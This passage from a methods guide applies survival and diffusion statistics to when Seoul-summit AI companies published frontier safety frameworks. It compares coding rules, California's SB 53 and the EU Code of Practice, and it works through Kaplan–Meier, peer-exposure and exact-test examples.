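Giving each month its own constant, α(t), avoids assuming how the hazard changes over time, but in most months the constant has no finite estimate. If fifteen companies are at risk and none adopts, the likelihood for that month is (1 − h)¹⁵, which is largest when the hazard h is zero. The logit of zero is minus infinity, so the software either reports an enormous negative number with an even larger standard error or drops the month. If every company at risk adopts, the constant goes to plus infinity. The complementary log-log link has the same problem.

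At least 19 of the 27 months between September 2023 and November 2025 had no adoption by a Seoul signatory. There are three usual remedies. The first is to group months into longer periods, each with at least one company that adopts and one that does not. The second is to model time as a smooth function, such as a straight line or a low-order polynomial, with the deadline variable to account for the spike. This uses fewer parameters and draws on neighbouring months to estimate each month's hazard. The third is Firth's penalised likelihood, which keeps the estimates finite. For a single month with fifteen companies and no adoption, it has the same effect as adding half an adoption and half a non-adoption, so the estimated hazard is 0.5/16, or 3.1%. That estimate comes almost entirely from the correction, and the true hazard may well have been lower.

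### The California law and the EU Code

A voluntary deadline changes how likely companies are to publish. A law can also change what publication means, because it may require a framework from a company that would never have chosen to write one. California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

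The main EU text is the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

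| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Signatories whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" |
| The framework | Published on the company's website, with limited redactions | Unredacted access for the EU's AI Office within five business days of internal approval |
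| What the public sees | The framework itself | A summary, only if and as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Review | At least once a year | Every 12 months from a model's release, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt the framework |
| Changes | Material modifications published within 30 days, with a justification | A changelog with a version number and date, and access for the AI Office within five business days |

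It can be hard to tell when SB 53 starts to cover a company. Training a large enough model counts as soon as it begins, but outsiders may not learn about it for months. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can pass the threshold without starting a new model. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so xAI's status under the law may have changed when SpaceX bought it in February 2026. The researcher needs a coverage variable that can change over time, with a range of possible start dates when the exact date is uncertain.

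The rule on modifications helps date revisions, but only to within 30 days. If a company publishes a modified framework on 15 June and gives no effective date, the change may have been made as early as 16 May. The company must review its framework every year but has to update it only "as appropriate", so a year without a new version is not evidence that the company skipped its review.

The legal definition also differs from the main coding rule. SB 53 requires companies to disclose their approach to thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and several other subjects, but according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company must comply with whatever it publishes, but it is not required to promise to halt development, so its framework could satisfy the law and still fail the test of METR's nine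 elements. The Code is stricter on thresholds because signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR presents this clause alongside the companies' own.

Under the Code, a company can have a framework that outsiders never see. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral as a signatory, but the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the company in June 2026. Mistral may have given one to the AI Office, or it may not yet have had to. In either case, Mistral counts as a non-adopter under the main rule. A study that counts unpublished frameworks can infer a latest possible adoption date from the Code, which requires signatories to approve their frameworks at least two weeks before placing a covered model on the market. This assumes that the signatory complied.

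Signing the Code is not an adoption event either. The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. The safety chapter applies to models from only a small number of developers, so IBM's signature, for example, doesn't show that IBM must write a framework.

### Three ways to code a required framework

A researcher can treat publishing a framework under a legal duty as the same event as publishing any other framework, and add a variable for whether the company was under the duty. This suits a study of when a company's policy becomes public.

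Voluntary and required adoption are competing events, each with its own monthly hazard, h_v and h_r. The probability that a company adopts in neither way during a month is 1 − h_v − h_r. A company is at risk of required adoption only once the law covers it, so the model should omit h_r for earlier months. A multinomial logit can estimate both hazards together if there are enough events of each kind.

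Each company is right-censored when the law begins to cover it, and its later rows are dropped. The remaining rows all describe companies that were free to choose whether to publish.

Suppose twelve companies have no framework when a legal duty to publish one begins, and the duty covers eight of them. In the first month, six of the eight publish to comply, and one of the other four publishes voluntarily.

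| Coding | Voluntary hazard | Required hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Same event | 7/12 = 58% for both kinds together | – |
| Competing event | 1/12 = 8% | 6/8 = 75% |
| End of observation | 1/4 = 25% | Not estimated |

The 58% figure would look like a sudden rise in enthusiasm for safety frameworks, or like imitation if the model included a peer-exposure variable. The 8% figure understates willingness to adopt, because it treats the eight covered companies as having declined to adopt voluntarily in a month when they had almost no opportunity to do so. The 25% figure avoids that mistake but describes only companies outside the law, which under SB 53 would mostly be smaller or further from the frontier. Because the companies dropped from observation are the largest ones and not a random subset, the model has to include company size.

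For a study of voluntary adoption, the best main choice is to end observation on the day SB 53 was enacted, because a company that published between then and the day the law took effect may have been preparing to comply. This choice affects few first adoptions so far. California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice, and it is uncertain whether the law covers any of the signatories that still had no framework in December 2025.

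### Anthropic's second framework

The clearest case is Anthropic, which already had a framework when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law.

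Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes a new framework that covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic will use it for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains the company's voluntary policy and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

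| Coding | Effect on first adoption | Effect on the history of revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Same event | None, because Anthropic adopted in September 2023 | One more entry, 219 days after version 2.2 and 67 days before version 3.0 |
| Competing event | None, because the voluntary event came first | A separate required event, 81 days after enactment |
| End of observation | None | The history stops in September 2025 and loses versions 3.0 to 3.4 |

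The new document should have its own entry, marked as required and linked to Anthropic's permanent identifier. It should not be treated as a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic kept both. Ending observation is the best choice for first adoptions, but here it would remove the version in which Anthropic dropped its general pledge to hold back.

That change also shows why the two documents need separate histories. Anthropic argued in December that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", and 67 days later it openly removed the pledge from its voluntary policy and gave its reasons. But if the compliance framework is the one that counts for SB 53, the duty to justify a material modification within 30 days probably applies only to changes in that document.

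Of METR's twelve companies, xAI is the only one whose first adoption might have been required. Its final framework is dated 20 August 2025, eighteen days after the EU rules took effect. xAI has also signed the safety chapter of the Code, though the Commission's list gives no date. If required adoptions are coded as the same event as voluntary ones, or as a competing event, xAI has an adoption in August. If observation ends when the EU rules begin, xAI is right-censored with July as its last row, and the dataset has eleven adoptions rather than twelve. But the Code did not oblige xAI to publish the whole text, and the company had been promising a final version since February. Without a statement from xAI that it published to comply, it is better to code the adoption as voluntary and include the EU rules as a variable that changes in August 2025.

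## The Seoul signatories coded under four rules

Fourteen of the twenty Seoul signatories say they have published a safety framework. METR lists twelve of them. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the documents and all nine of its elements in six. The table shows each company's coding under these four rules as of 31 December 2025. An asterisk means the exact day is unconfirmed.

| Company | Signed | First published | Document | Own claim | METR's list | Thresholds | All nine |
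|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21 May 2024 | 19 September 2023 | Final, since revised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 21 May 2024 | 18 December 2023 | Beta in use, then version 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 21 May 2024 (as Google) | Before 21 May 2024* | Final, since revised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | 7 February 2025* | 2024* | Final | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
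| Naver | 21 May 2024 | 17 June 2024 | Final, later called a beta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | 21 May 2024 | 3–6 February 2025* | Final, revised in July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 21 May 2024 | 6 February 2025* | Final | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | 21 May 2024 | 7 February 2025 | Summary of existing practices | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | 21 May 2024 | Early February 2025* | Final | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
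| Amazon | 21 May 2024 | About 9 February 2025* | Final | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 21 May 2024 | 11 February 2025 | Final | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | 7 February 2025* | 10 February–26 March 2025* | Final, probably revised | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Samsung | 21 May 2024 | By 26 March 2025* | Framework for on-device AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | 21 May 2024 | 20 August 2025* | Final (draft 10 February) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
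| Inflection AI | 21 May 2024 | None | – | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral AI | 21 May 2024 | None | – | No | No | No | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | 21 May 2024 | None | – | No | No | No | No |
| Zhipu AI | 21 May 2024 | None | – | No | No | No | No |
| MiniMax | 7 February 2025* | None | – | No | No | No | No |
| 01.AI | 7 February 2025* | None | – | No | No | No | No |

### How firm the dates are

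The four signature dates in February 2025 are the day the names appeared on the British government's list, according to MLex, so the signatories may have signed earlier.

Naver's framework has three possible publication dates. Naver announced it on 17 June 2024, and the document carries the same date (Naver, 2024). The English version on the company's technology blog is dated 7 August (Naver, 2024). Lee (2026), a reporter for the Korean news outlet Edaily, says Naver unveiled the framework at the Seoul summit in May. The company's own announcement takes precedence.

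The status of Naver's 2024 document is less clear, but June 2024 is the better adoption date. In version 2.0, Naver calls the 2024 text a beta, although the 2024 cover has no such label. Lee reports that Naver announced version 2.0 on 8 July 2026, so a rule that excludes beta versions would move Naver's adoption back by more than two years because of a label the company added afterwards. Naver had already said in 2024 that it would assess its most capable systems every three months and hold back systems that needed extensive safety measures until it had reduced the risks.

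Several of the February dates depend on file names. METR's March 2025 report links to G42's framework at an address containing the digits 1738822182. If those digits are a Unix timestamp, which counts seconds from the start of 1970, they correspond to the morning of 6 February 2025. Amazon's file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests a final version on 9 February. A timestamp shows when someone uploaded a file, and a date in a file name shows roughly when someone saved it, so either company could have published its framework later. Microsoft's file name contains no date.

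Nvidia probably published no later than 26 March, which leaves 45 possible days instead of 50. In its example framework, METR (2025) links to its March report at an address with that date. The March report also links to Samsung's document, so Samsung has the same latest date.

### From twenty companies to seventeen

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before the summit, so their first adoptions cannot show what companies did after promising to publish. Without them, seventeen signatories remain. By the end of 2025, the table gives these totals:

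- eleven adopters if IBM's and Samsung's documents count;
- nine on METR's list;
- six with capability thresholds (Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI);
- three with all nine elements (Meta, G42 and Microsoft).

The last two totals combine first publication dates with METR's scores from December 2025, which are based on later versions of some documents. The table may therefore give a February date for an evaluation schedule that Meta added only in its July revision.

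The total for thresholds drops to five if Stelling and colleagues are right that xAI removed its thresholds. Naver could also be a borderline case because it promises an extra evaluation if a system's capabilities rapidly increase more than sixfold, but that rule determines when Naver tests a system. METR's threshold element requires a developer to specify a level of capability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards.

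### Magic published before it signed

Alaga and colleagues included Magic's policy among the four frameworks they counted in 2024. METR's list, which seems to be roughly chronological, puts Magic between Google DeepMind and Naver. This suggests Magic published its policy between May and August 2024. August is the later limit because METR may have used the date of Naver's English version. The exact day is unconfirmed, but any date in 2024 is earlier than 7 February 2025. Magic could have signed before publishing only if it had agreed to the commitments months before the government listed it.

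A company that adopted a framework before signing cannot enter the risk set. Magic did so under two of the rules, which count nine adopters on METR's list and six with thresholds. Excluding Magic leaves eight and five adoptions that followed a signature. Under the rule requiring all nine elements, Magic has not adopted, so it enters the risk set in February 2025 like the other late signatories.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

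The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to estimate a survival curve without assuming how the hazard changes over time. At each time when at least one company adopts, let n be the number of companies at risk just before and d the number that adopt. Then

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all adoption times up to t

This is the survival formula from the first section, with the observed fraction d/n in place of the hazard. The curve stays flat in periods without an adoption. Censored companies and late entrants change n but do not directly move the curve. The median time to adoption is the first time when S(t) is 0.5 or lower. If the curve never falls that far, the median cannot be estimated from the data.

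The clock starts here on 21 May 2024 with thirteen companies at risk. Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI join on 7 February 2025, and observation closes on 31 December 2025. For several companies the last evidence is METR's December list, so the calculation assumes that none of them published in the last days of the year. Under the rule that follows METR's list, the curve is:

| Date | What happens | At risk, n | Adoptions, d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
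|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2024 | Naver adopts | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.923 |
| 3–6 February 2025 | Meta and G42 adopt | 12 | 2 | 10/12 | 0.769 |
| 7 February | Three companies enter | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0.769 |
| 7–11 February | Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere adopt | 13 | 3 | 10/13 | 0.592 |
| By 26 March | Nvidia adopts | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.533 |
| 20 August | xAI adopts | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.473 |

The estimated share adopting by the end of 2025 is 1 − 0.473, or 53%. The median time to adoption is 456 days, or 15 months, because the curve first falls below 0.5 when xAI adopts. Grouping companies in one row doesn't change the result as long as no other company enters or leaves the sample between their adoptions. For example, taking Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere one at a time gives 12/13 × 11/12 × 10/11 = 10/13, the same as grouping them.

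Eight of the sixteen companies ever at risk (50%) adopted a framework. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is slightly higher because the three late entrants were not yet at risk when Naver, Meta and G42 published, so those adoptions came from a smaller group. In effect, the estimate applies to a company that signed in Seoul, and it assumes that the late signatories behaved like the others from the day they joined.

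Requiring capability thresholds leaves Naver, Cohere and Nvidia in the risk set until the end:

| Date | What happens | At risk, n | Adoptions, d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 February 2025 | Meta and G42 adopt | 13 | 2 | 11/13 | 0.846 |
| 7 February | Three companies enter | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.846 |
| 7–11 February | Microsoft and Amazon adopt | 14 | 2 | 12/14 | 0.725 |
| 20 August | xAI adopts | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.665 |

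Only 34% of the signatories adopt by the end of 2025, so there is no median time to adoption. If xAI's final text has no thresholds, the share falls to 27% and the survival curve ends at 0.725.

The unconfirmed dates matter only when they change the order of adoptions and entries. If Microsoft published before 7 February, for example, the share under METR's list is 54% instead of 53% and the median is the same. Converting the dates to months changes the results more. If the three late signatories get their first monthly row in March, all five February adoptions come from a risk set of twelve. The share then rises to 57%, and the median moves from August to March, assuming Nvidia published that month. Daily dates, even approximate ones, are therefore better for this calculation.

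With so few companies, both curves are imprecise. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for the standard error of S(t), is

SE = S(t) × √(sum of d / [n(n − d)])

For METR's list, it gives a standard error of 0.126 at the end of 2025 and a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 77% for the share adopting. For the thresholds rule, the interval is 10% to 57%. These intervals assume that companies adopt independently, which is doubtful when they face the same deadline. They also account only for chance, not for uncertainty about the coding rule.

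### Results under the four rules

The same calculation gives these results for the remaining two rules.

| Rule | Adopters among the seventeen | Adoptions after signing | Share adopting by the end of 2025 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own claim | 11 | 10 | 65% | 9–10 months |
| METR's list | 9 | 8 | 53% | 15 months |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 5 | 34% | Not reached |
| All nine elements | 3 | 3 | 21% | Not reached |

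The median for the first rule is a range because the dates of Samsung's and Nvidia's documents are uncertain. The last row uses Meta's original publication date. If Meta met the strictest rule only in July, the share is 19%.

A researcher using the first rule could report that about two-thirds of signatories kept their promise, typically around the deadline. A researcher applying the strictest rule to the same companies and documents could report that only about one-fifth did.

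### Changing one choice at a time

The next table starts from the two hand calculations and changes one other choice in each row.

| Change | METR's list: share | METR's list: median | Thresholds: share | Thresholds: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 15 months | 34% | Not reached |
| xAI's draft counts | 53% | 9–10 months | 34% | Not reached |
| Clock starts in September 2023 | 60% | 17 months | 45% | Not reached |
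| MiniMax and 01.AI left out | 58% | 9–10 months | 37% | Not reached |

Counting xAI's draft moves its adoption from August to February. The share at the end of 2025 stays the same, because xAI has adopted by then either way. But the curve falls below 0.5 about five months earlier, when Nvidia publishes its framework.

If the clock starts with Anthropic's policy on 19 September 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong in the data again, because leaving them out would exclude companies for adopting early. This row therefore covers all twenty signatories and treats each as at risk from the start, which is a generous assumption for the younger ones. With no late entry and no censoring before the end of 2025, the estimated share is the number of adopters divided by twenty. The median falls on 11 February 2025, when Cohere became the tenth adopter. Excluding Anthropic, which adopted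 at time zero, gives a share of 58% and a median of 17 to 18 months.

Much of this change comes from adding the three early adopters. If the researcher keeps the seventeen companies and only starts the clock earlier, the share under METR's list stays at 53%. The median rises from 15 to 23 months but still falls on the same day in August 2025.

**MiniMax and 01.AI.** MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia all joined the list three days before the Paris deadline, so the researcher should keep all three or drop all three. The argument for dropping MiniMax and 01.AI is that they hardly had time to write a framework, but it applies equally to Nvidia, which published one. Dropping only the two that did not publish selects companies by their outcome, which is why the share rises to 58%. Without all three, the share is 54% and the median is 15 months, almost exactly the original result.

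Wrongly keeping Magic in the risk set by moving its adoption to the day it signed has a similar effect. The share under METR's list rises to 56% and the median drops to 9 or 10 months.

The share of signatories adopting a framework depends more on how a framework is defined than on any of the changes in the last table. Moving from METR's list to the thresholds rule lowers the share by 19 percentage points, while none of those changes moves it by more than 7 points under METR's list or 11 under the thresholds rule. The definition also determines whether there is a median.

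Under METR's list, the median is sensitive to small changes because the curve is close to 0.5. The curve stays at 0.533 from Nvidia's adoption until August, so lowering it by a little over three points moves the median by about five months. The share of signatories that had adopted by a fixed date is a safer figure to report. Under METR's list, that share was 41% by 11 February 2025 and 53% by the end of the year.

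### The non-publishers in late 2026

Six signatories have no document. For four of them (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute), the latest dated evidence of this is METR's December list. For Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, the evidence runs to June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute recommended in its summer index that both publish a full safety framework.

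Mistral came last in that index and disputed the method. According to *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP report on Boursorama, the company argued that the index penalises open-weight models. Customers can download and modify these models, decide how to deploy them, and build the safety controls they need. Mistral also said that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The first argument may be a fair objection to some of the grades, although the three Chinese companies ranked above Mistral also release many open-weight models. Neither argument affects the coding, because Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework whether its models were open or closed, and complying with EU rules does not necessarily make a framework public.

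Mistral also remains clearly at risk of adopting. On 6 October 2026, it released a preview of Large 4, its most capable model so far, and said the model ranked among the top five worldwide on an independent cybersecurity index. Before releasing the weights, Mistral had cybersecurity specialists, selected partners and state authorities test a version with reduced moderation. The model was available for download by 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). The tests covered only this model, so they don't count as a framework under the main rule.

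Z.ai has gone somewhat further. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the company planned to delay the open weights of its GLM-5.3 model by up to two weeks to strengthen protections against offensive use. The magazine describes this as the first time a Chinese developer has cited safety as the reason for delaying a release. Z.ai also restricted the model's most sensitive cyber capabilities to verified users. These measures concern a single model, as Mistral's tests do.

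The recent evidence on MiniMax is indirect. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including MiniMax and Z.ai, had released by 15 September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results that could be matched to the specific model, and only nine had them at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. This makes it less likely that a MiniMax framework was overlooked, but a company can publish a policy without test results, so MiniMax's last confirmed month does not change.

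Using this evidence to extend the curve into 2026 could distort it. Eight companies are still at risk at the end of 2025 under METR's list, which also counts IBM and Samsung as non-adopters. Suppose the researcher confirms that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in the autumn of 2026, treats the other six as censored in December 2025, and then finds that Mistral has published. With only two companies at risk, the factor is 1/2 and S(t) falls from 0.473 to 0.237. If the researcher had also confirmed that the other six had not published, the factor would be 7/8 and S(t) would fall only to 0.414. The researcher should therefore check all eight companies up to the same date before adding any new adoption.

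## Diffusion models with few adopters

Diffusion researchers test for imitation by adding peer exposure to the monthly regression. Its coefficient shows whether companies are more likely to adopt a framework after their peers do. With only a dozen adoptions, the estimate depends heavily on which companies count as peers, on a few uncertain dates and on when the study ends.

### The regression

For company i in month t, the usual model is

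ln(h(i,t) / (1 − h(i,t))) = α(t) + βx(i,t) + δE(i,t)

The left-hand side is the logit of the hazard, h, meaning the logarithm of the odds of adopting that month. The baseline, α(t), allows the hazard to change over time, and x is a characteristic of the company, such as its size. Peer exposure, E, is

E(i,t) = the sum of w(i,j) × A(j,t−1) over all other companies j

where w(i,j) is 1 if company j is a peer of company i, and A(j,t−1) is 1 if j had adopted by the end of the previous month. Because of the one-month lag, companies that publish in the same month do not count as influences on each other. Berry and Berry lagged their budget variable for a similar reason, since a new lottery could raise the revenue that was supposed to explain it.

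Each additional peer that has adopted multiplies a company's odds of adopting in a given month by exp(δ). If δ is 0.5 and the monthly hazard is 2% when no peers have adopted, the hazard rises to 8.4% when three have.

### Which companies count as peers

Berry and Berry considered three meanings of a "nearby" state: a state in the same region, a state that others in the region regard as a leader, and a state that shares a border. They rejected fixed regions as arbitrary and had no data on leaders, so they used borders. AI companies have no borders, but there are several candidates for w:

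- **Same country.** Headquarters are easy to code, but eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories are American.
- **Shared investor or cloud provider.** Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic. The researcher needs the date of each tie, and private companies don't disclose them all.
- **Frontier Model Forum.** The researcher needs joining dates.
- **Direct competitors.** Someone has to decide who competes with whom, preferably before looking at the adoption dates.

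These choices imply different explanations. Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus on three broad classes of diffusion mechanism: learning, emulation and competition. The Forum is a plausible place for learning, because members can discuss how a policy works in practice. Competitors matter more if a company fears losing customers to a rival with a framework. But a positive δ does not prove which mechanism is responsible, since Forum members also compete with each other.

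The next table gives the exposure of five companies at the start of February 2025. According to METR's list, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver had adopted frameworks by then.

| Company | All signatories | Same country | Share of same-country peers | Forum members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 40% | 3 |
| Nvidia | 5 | 4 | 40% | 0 |
| Samsung | 5 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| G42 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
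| Cohere | 5 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

Berry and Berry got similar results whether they used the number or the percentage of neighbouring states with a lottery. The two measures may give different results for these companies. Meta has four times Samsung's exposure to companies in its own country by number, but less by share, because Samsung's only Korean peer had adopted. Cohere has no Canadian peer among the signatories, so its share is undefined.

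### One wrong date

Unlike an error in a company's size, an error in its adoption date affects other companies' rows as well as its own, because it changes the exposure of every company that counts it as a peer.

In the invented table in the first section, Alder adopts in month 3 and Cedar in month 5. Five rows have at least one earlier adopter, and one of them records an adoption, a hazard of 20%, compared with 17% for rows with no earlier adopter. If Alder's month 3 document was only a draft and the final version came in month 5, Cedar no longer has an earlier adopter. That leaves only one row with an earlier adopter and no adoption in it, so the apparent peer effect changes from positive to negative.

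If a researcher does not count OpenAI's beta framework as adoption, OpenAI's adoption date moves from December 2023 to April 2025. The count of all earlier adopters then falls by one for every other company at risk from January 2024 to April 2025. If all twenty signatories are at risk from September 2023, this changes about 240 of some 380 rows. A researcher who corrects a date must therefore rebuild the exposure column for the whole dataset.

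### Eighty-three state policies

Mallinson and Jansa tested how much the results of diffusion studies depend on when researchers carry them out. From a database of American state policies, they took all 83 that began spreading in 1964 or later, had reached at least 42 states, and had an adoption period of at least five years. Eighteen of these had reached all fifty states.

For each policy, they fitted a logit model to the early adoptions, then added the data up to the next year with an adoption and refitted it, repeating this until the data ended. The first model generally ran through the fifth year with adoptions, because estimates from shorter periods varied wildly and some models ran into perfect separation (explained in the example after next). For lotteries, the first model covers 1964 to 1973 and five adopters, the second adds Maine in 1974, and the last ends in 2013 with 44 adopters.

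Every model had the same ten predictors. Two measured influence from other states, using the proportion of neighbours that had adopted and how ideologically close a state was to earlier adopters. The others covered congressional attention, direct democracy, divided government, the professionalism of the legislature, income, population and time.

The coefficients on neighbours changed substantially when a model had fewer than about 20 adoptions. Most kept their sign, but five fell to around −100 in models with only a few adopters. Above 20 adoptions, the coefficients appeared to level off.

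Statistical significance did not settle down in the same way. Mallinson and Jansa had expected p-values to fall and stabilise as the data grew, and they write that this "proved to be completely wrong". Only 22 of the 83 policies (27%) ever had a neighbour effect with p below 0.05, even in a single model. Three of them show how differently the results could develop:

| Policy | p-value for neighbours as adoptions accumulate |
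|---|---|
| Lotteries | Above 0.05 in the first model, well below it from the second onwards |
| Tougher penalties for shoplifting | Below 0.05 only in the second model, then rises above 0.9 |
| Protections for victims of sex crimes | Above 0.05 with 30 adopters, then below, above again with 40, and below with 48 |

Even for lotteries, the coefficient shrank as years after 1988, just after Berry and Berry's study ends, were added to the data. The coefficients on ideology were steadier, but their p-values were just as erratic. For anti-hazing laws, ideology was significant only when the data included 16 to 19 adopters. Cox models gave very similar results, so changing the estimator does not solve the problem.

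Mallinson and Jansa suggest two causes. A neighbour variable is built from earlier adoptions, so each new adoption changes the variable as well as the outcome. The reasons for adopting may also change as a policy spreads. In their account, the first adopters have more resources and wider networks, later ones respond more to public opinion and the example of others, and the last may wait for a political or institutional change. A study that ends early averages over the early adopters only. For example, a 2018 study by Mallinson and Hannah found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the effect disappeared when they updated the data.

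The threshold of about 20 adoptions should not be treated as a general rule. With ten predictors, 20 adoptions is only two per predictor, and the estimates from a smaller model might stabilize after fewer adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa say that no minimum number of adoptions exists and that their models do not fully explain any one policy. They also selected policies that eventually spread to most states, so their results may not apply to a policy that stalls.

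### What twelve adoptions can detect

Mallinson and Jansa mention that, as peer reviewers, they have seen early studies with only 8 to 12 adoptions out of a possible 50. METR's list has 12 adoptions out of a possible 20. The higher share does little to improve precision, which depends mainly on the number of adoptions. Even if all eight remaining signatories published frameworks, there would be only 20 adoptions.

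About 3% of the company-months contain an adoption, almost exactly the figure for Berry and Berry's state-years, but they had 27 adoptions. A standard approximation shows what this means in practice. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect at the 5% level, with a characteristic that half the companies share, the effect must satisfy

ln(hazard ratio) = 2.8 / √(d/4)

where d is the number of adoptions. With 27 adoptions, the characteristic must nearly triple the hazard. With twelve, it must multiply it by five.

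Only some of the twelve adoptions help estimate the effect of peer exposure. Anthropic adopted first, so it had no earlier adopter to follow, and five of the other eleven adoptions fall in the month of the Paris deadline. If the model includes a variable for that month, only six adoptions remain for estimating the effect of the total number of earlier adopters. That number also never falls, so its effect is hard to distinguish from a time trend.

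One peer variable and one control, such as the deadline, are about as much as these data can support. *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister 2008) describes time, its square and its cube as a simple way to model the baseline hazard. Here those three terms alone would leave four adoptions per coefficient, so a linear time term or the deadline variable is a better use of the data.

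### Perfect separation in February 2025

Perfect separation occurs when a variable predicts the outcome without error for some or all observations. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum is an example. Of the fifteen signatories at risk in February 2025, three (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) were among the six members that Zhang and colleagues name.

| | Adopted in February | Did not adopt | Total |
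|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other signatories | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The logit for the other companies is ln(2/10), or −1.61, and the model adds a coefficient, b, for members. The probability that all three members adopt is 0.21 if b is 2, 0.77 if b is 4 and 0.96 if b is 6. This probability keeps rising towards 1 as b increases, so the best estimate of b is infinite. The estimated coefficient for a month in which every company adopts is infinite for the same reason. The standard error of b is enormous, which a reader could mistake for evidence of no effect.

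Firth's penalised likelihood, which here amounts to adding half a company to each of the four cells, gives a finite estimate. The odds are then 3.5/0.5 for members and 2.5/10.5 for the others, so the odds ratio is 29. The 95% interval, calculated from the penalised likelihood, runs from about 2 to more than 4,000. The method makes the estimate usable but does not make up for the lack of information about members that did not adopt.

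Dropping the variable would be a poor solution because it would remove the strongest association in the table. Boehmke notes that pooling the components of a policy can also help with perfect prediction. Amazon's framework, for example, lacks a condition for halting development, so a pooled model would include a component that a member had not adopted, although it would still include only three members.

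The result also provides little evidence about influence. Every member at risk had three Forum peers with frameworks and every non-member had none, so exposure that month equals three times the membership indicator. Members may have learned from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but companies that join an industry body for frontier safety may also be the ones most likely to write a framework anyway.

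### Exact tests under different codings

An exact test avoids estimating a coefficient. If membership made no difference and every company were equally likely to publish, February's five adopters could have been any of the 3,003 possible groups of five from the fifteen companies. Of these groups, 66 contain all three members, so the probability that all three would be among the five adopters is 66/3,003, or 0.022.

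This is a simple permutation test. For the full monthly dataset, the researcher would keep the peer ties fixed, shuffle the adoption histories among companies that entered the risk set at the same time, and recalculate exposure and δ. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often chance alone gives a δ as large as the observed one.

Shuffling only among companies that share a characteristic controls for that characteristic without adding a coefficient. Seven American signatories were at risk in February, and the three that adopted were the only Forum members among them. A random shuffle would produce this match with probability 1 in 35, or 0.029, so the association is not just a difference between American and foreign companies. It could still reflect size or resources.

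The test is exact only for a given set of codes. The following table repeats it with other defensible or possible ones.

| Coding | At risk | Adopted in February | Forum members among them | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's list | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0.022 |
| Capability thresholds | 16 | 4 | 3 | 0.007 |
| All nine elements | 17 | 3 | 2 | 0.063 |
| METR's list, Nvidia dated to February | 15 | 6 | 3 | 0.044 |
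| The same, and xAI's draft counts | 15 | 7 | 3 | 0.077 |
| Own claim, with Nvidia, Samsung and xAI's draft in February | 15 | 9 | 3 | 0.185 |

Under the nine-element rule, Amazon no longer adopts, so the perfect separation disappears too.

A larger analysis can automate this check. The researcher can draw Nvidia's unknown publication day at random from the possible dates. Whether a draft counts, however, is a choice of definition with no true probability, so it is better to list the results for each definition than to average them.

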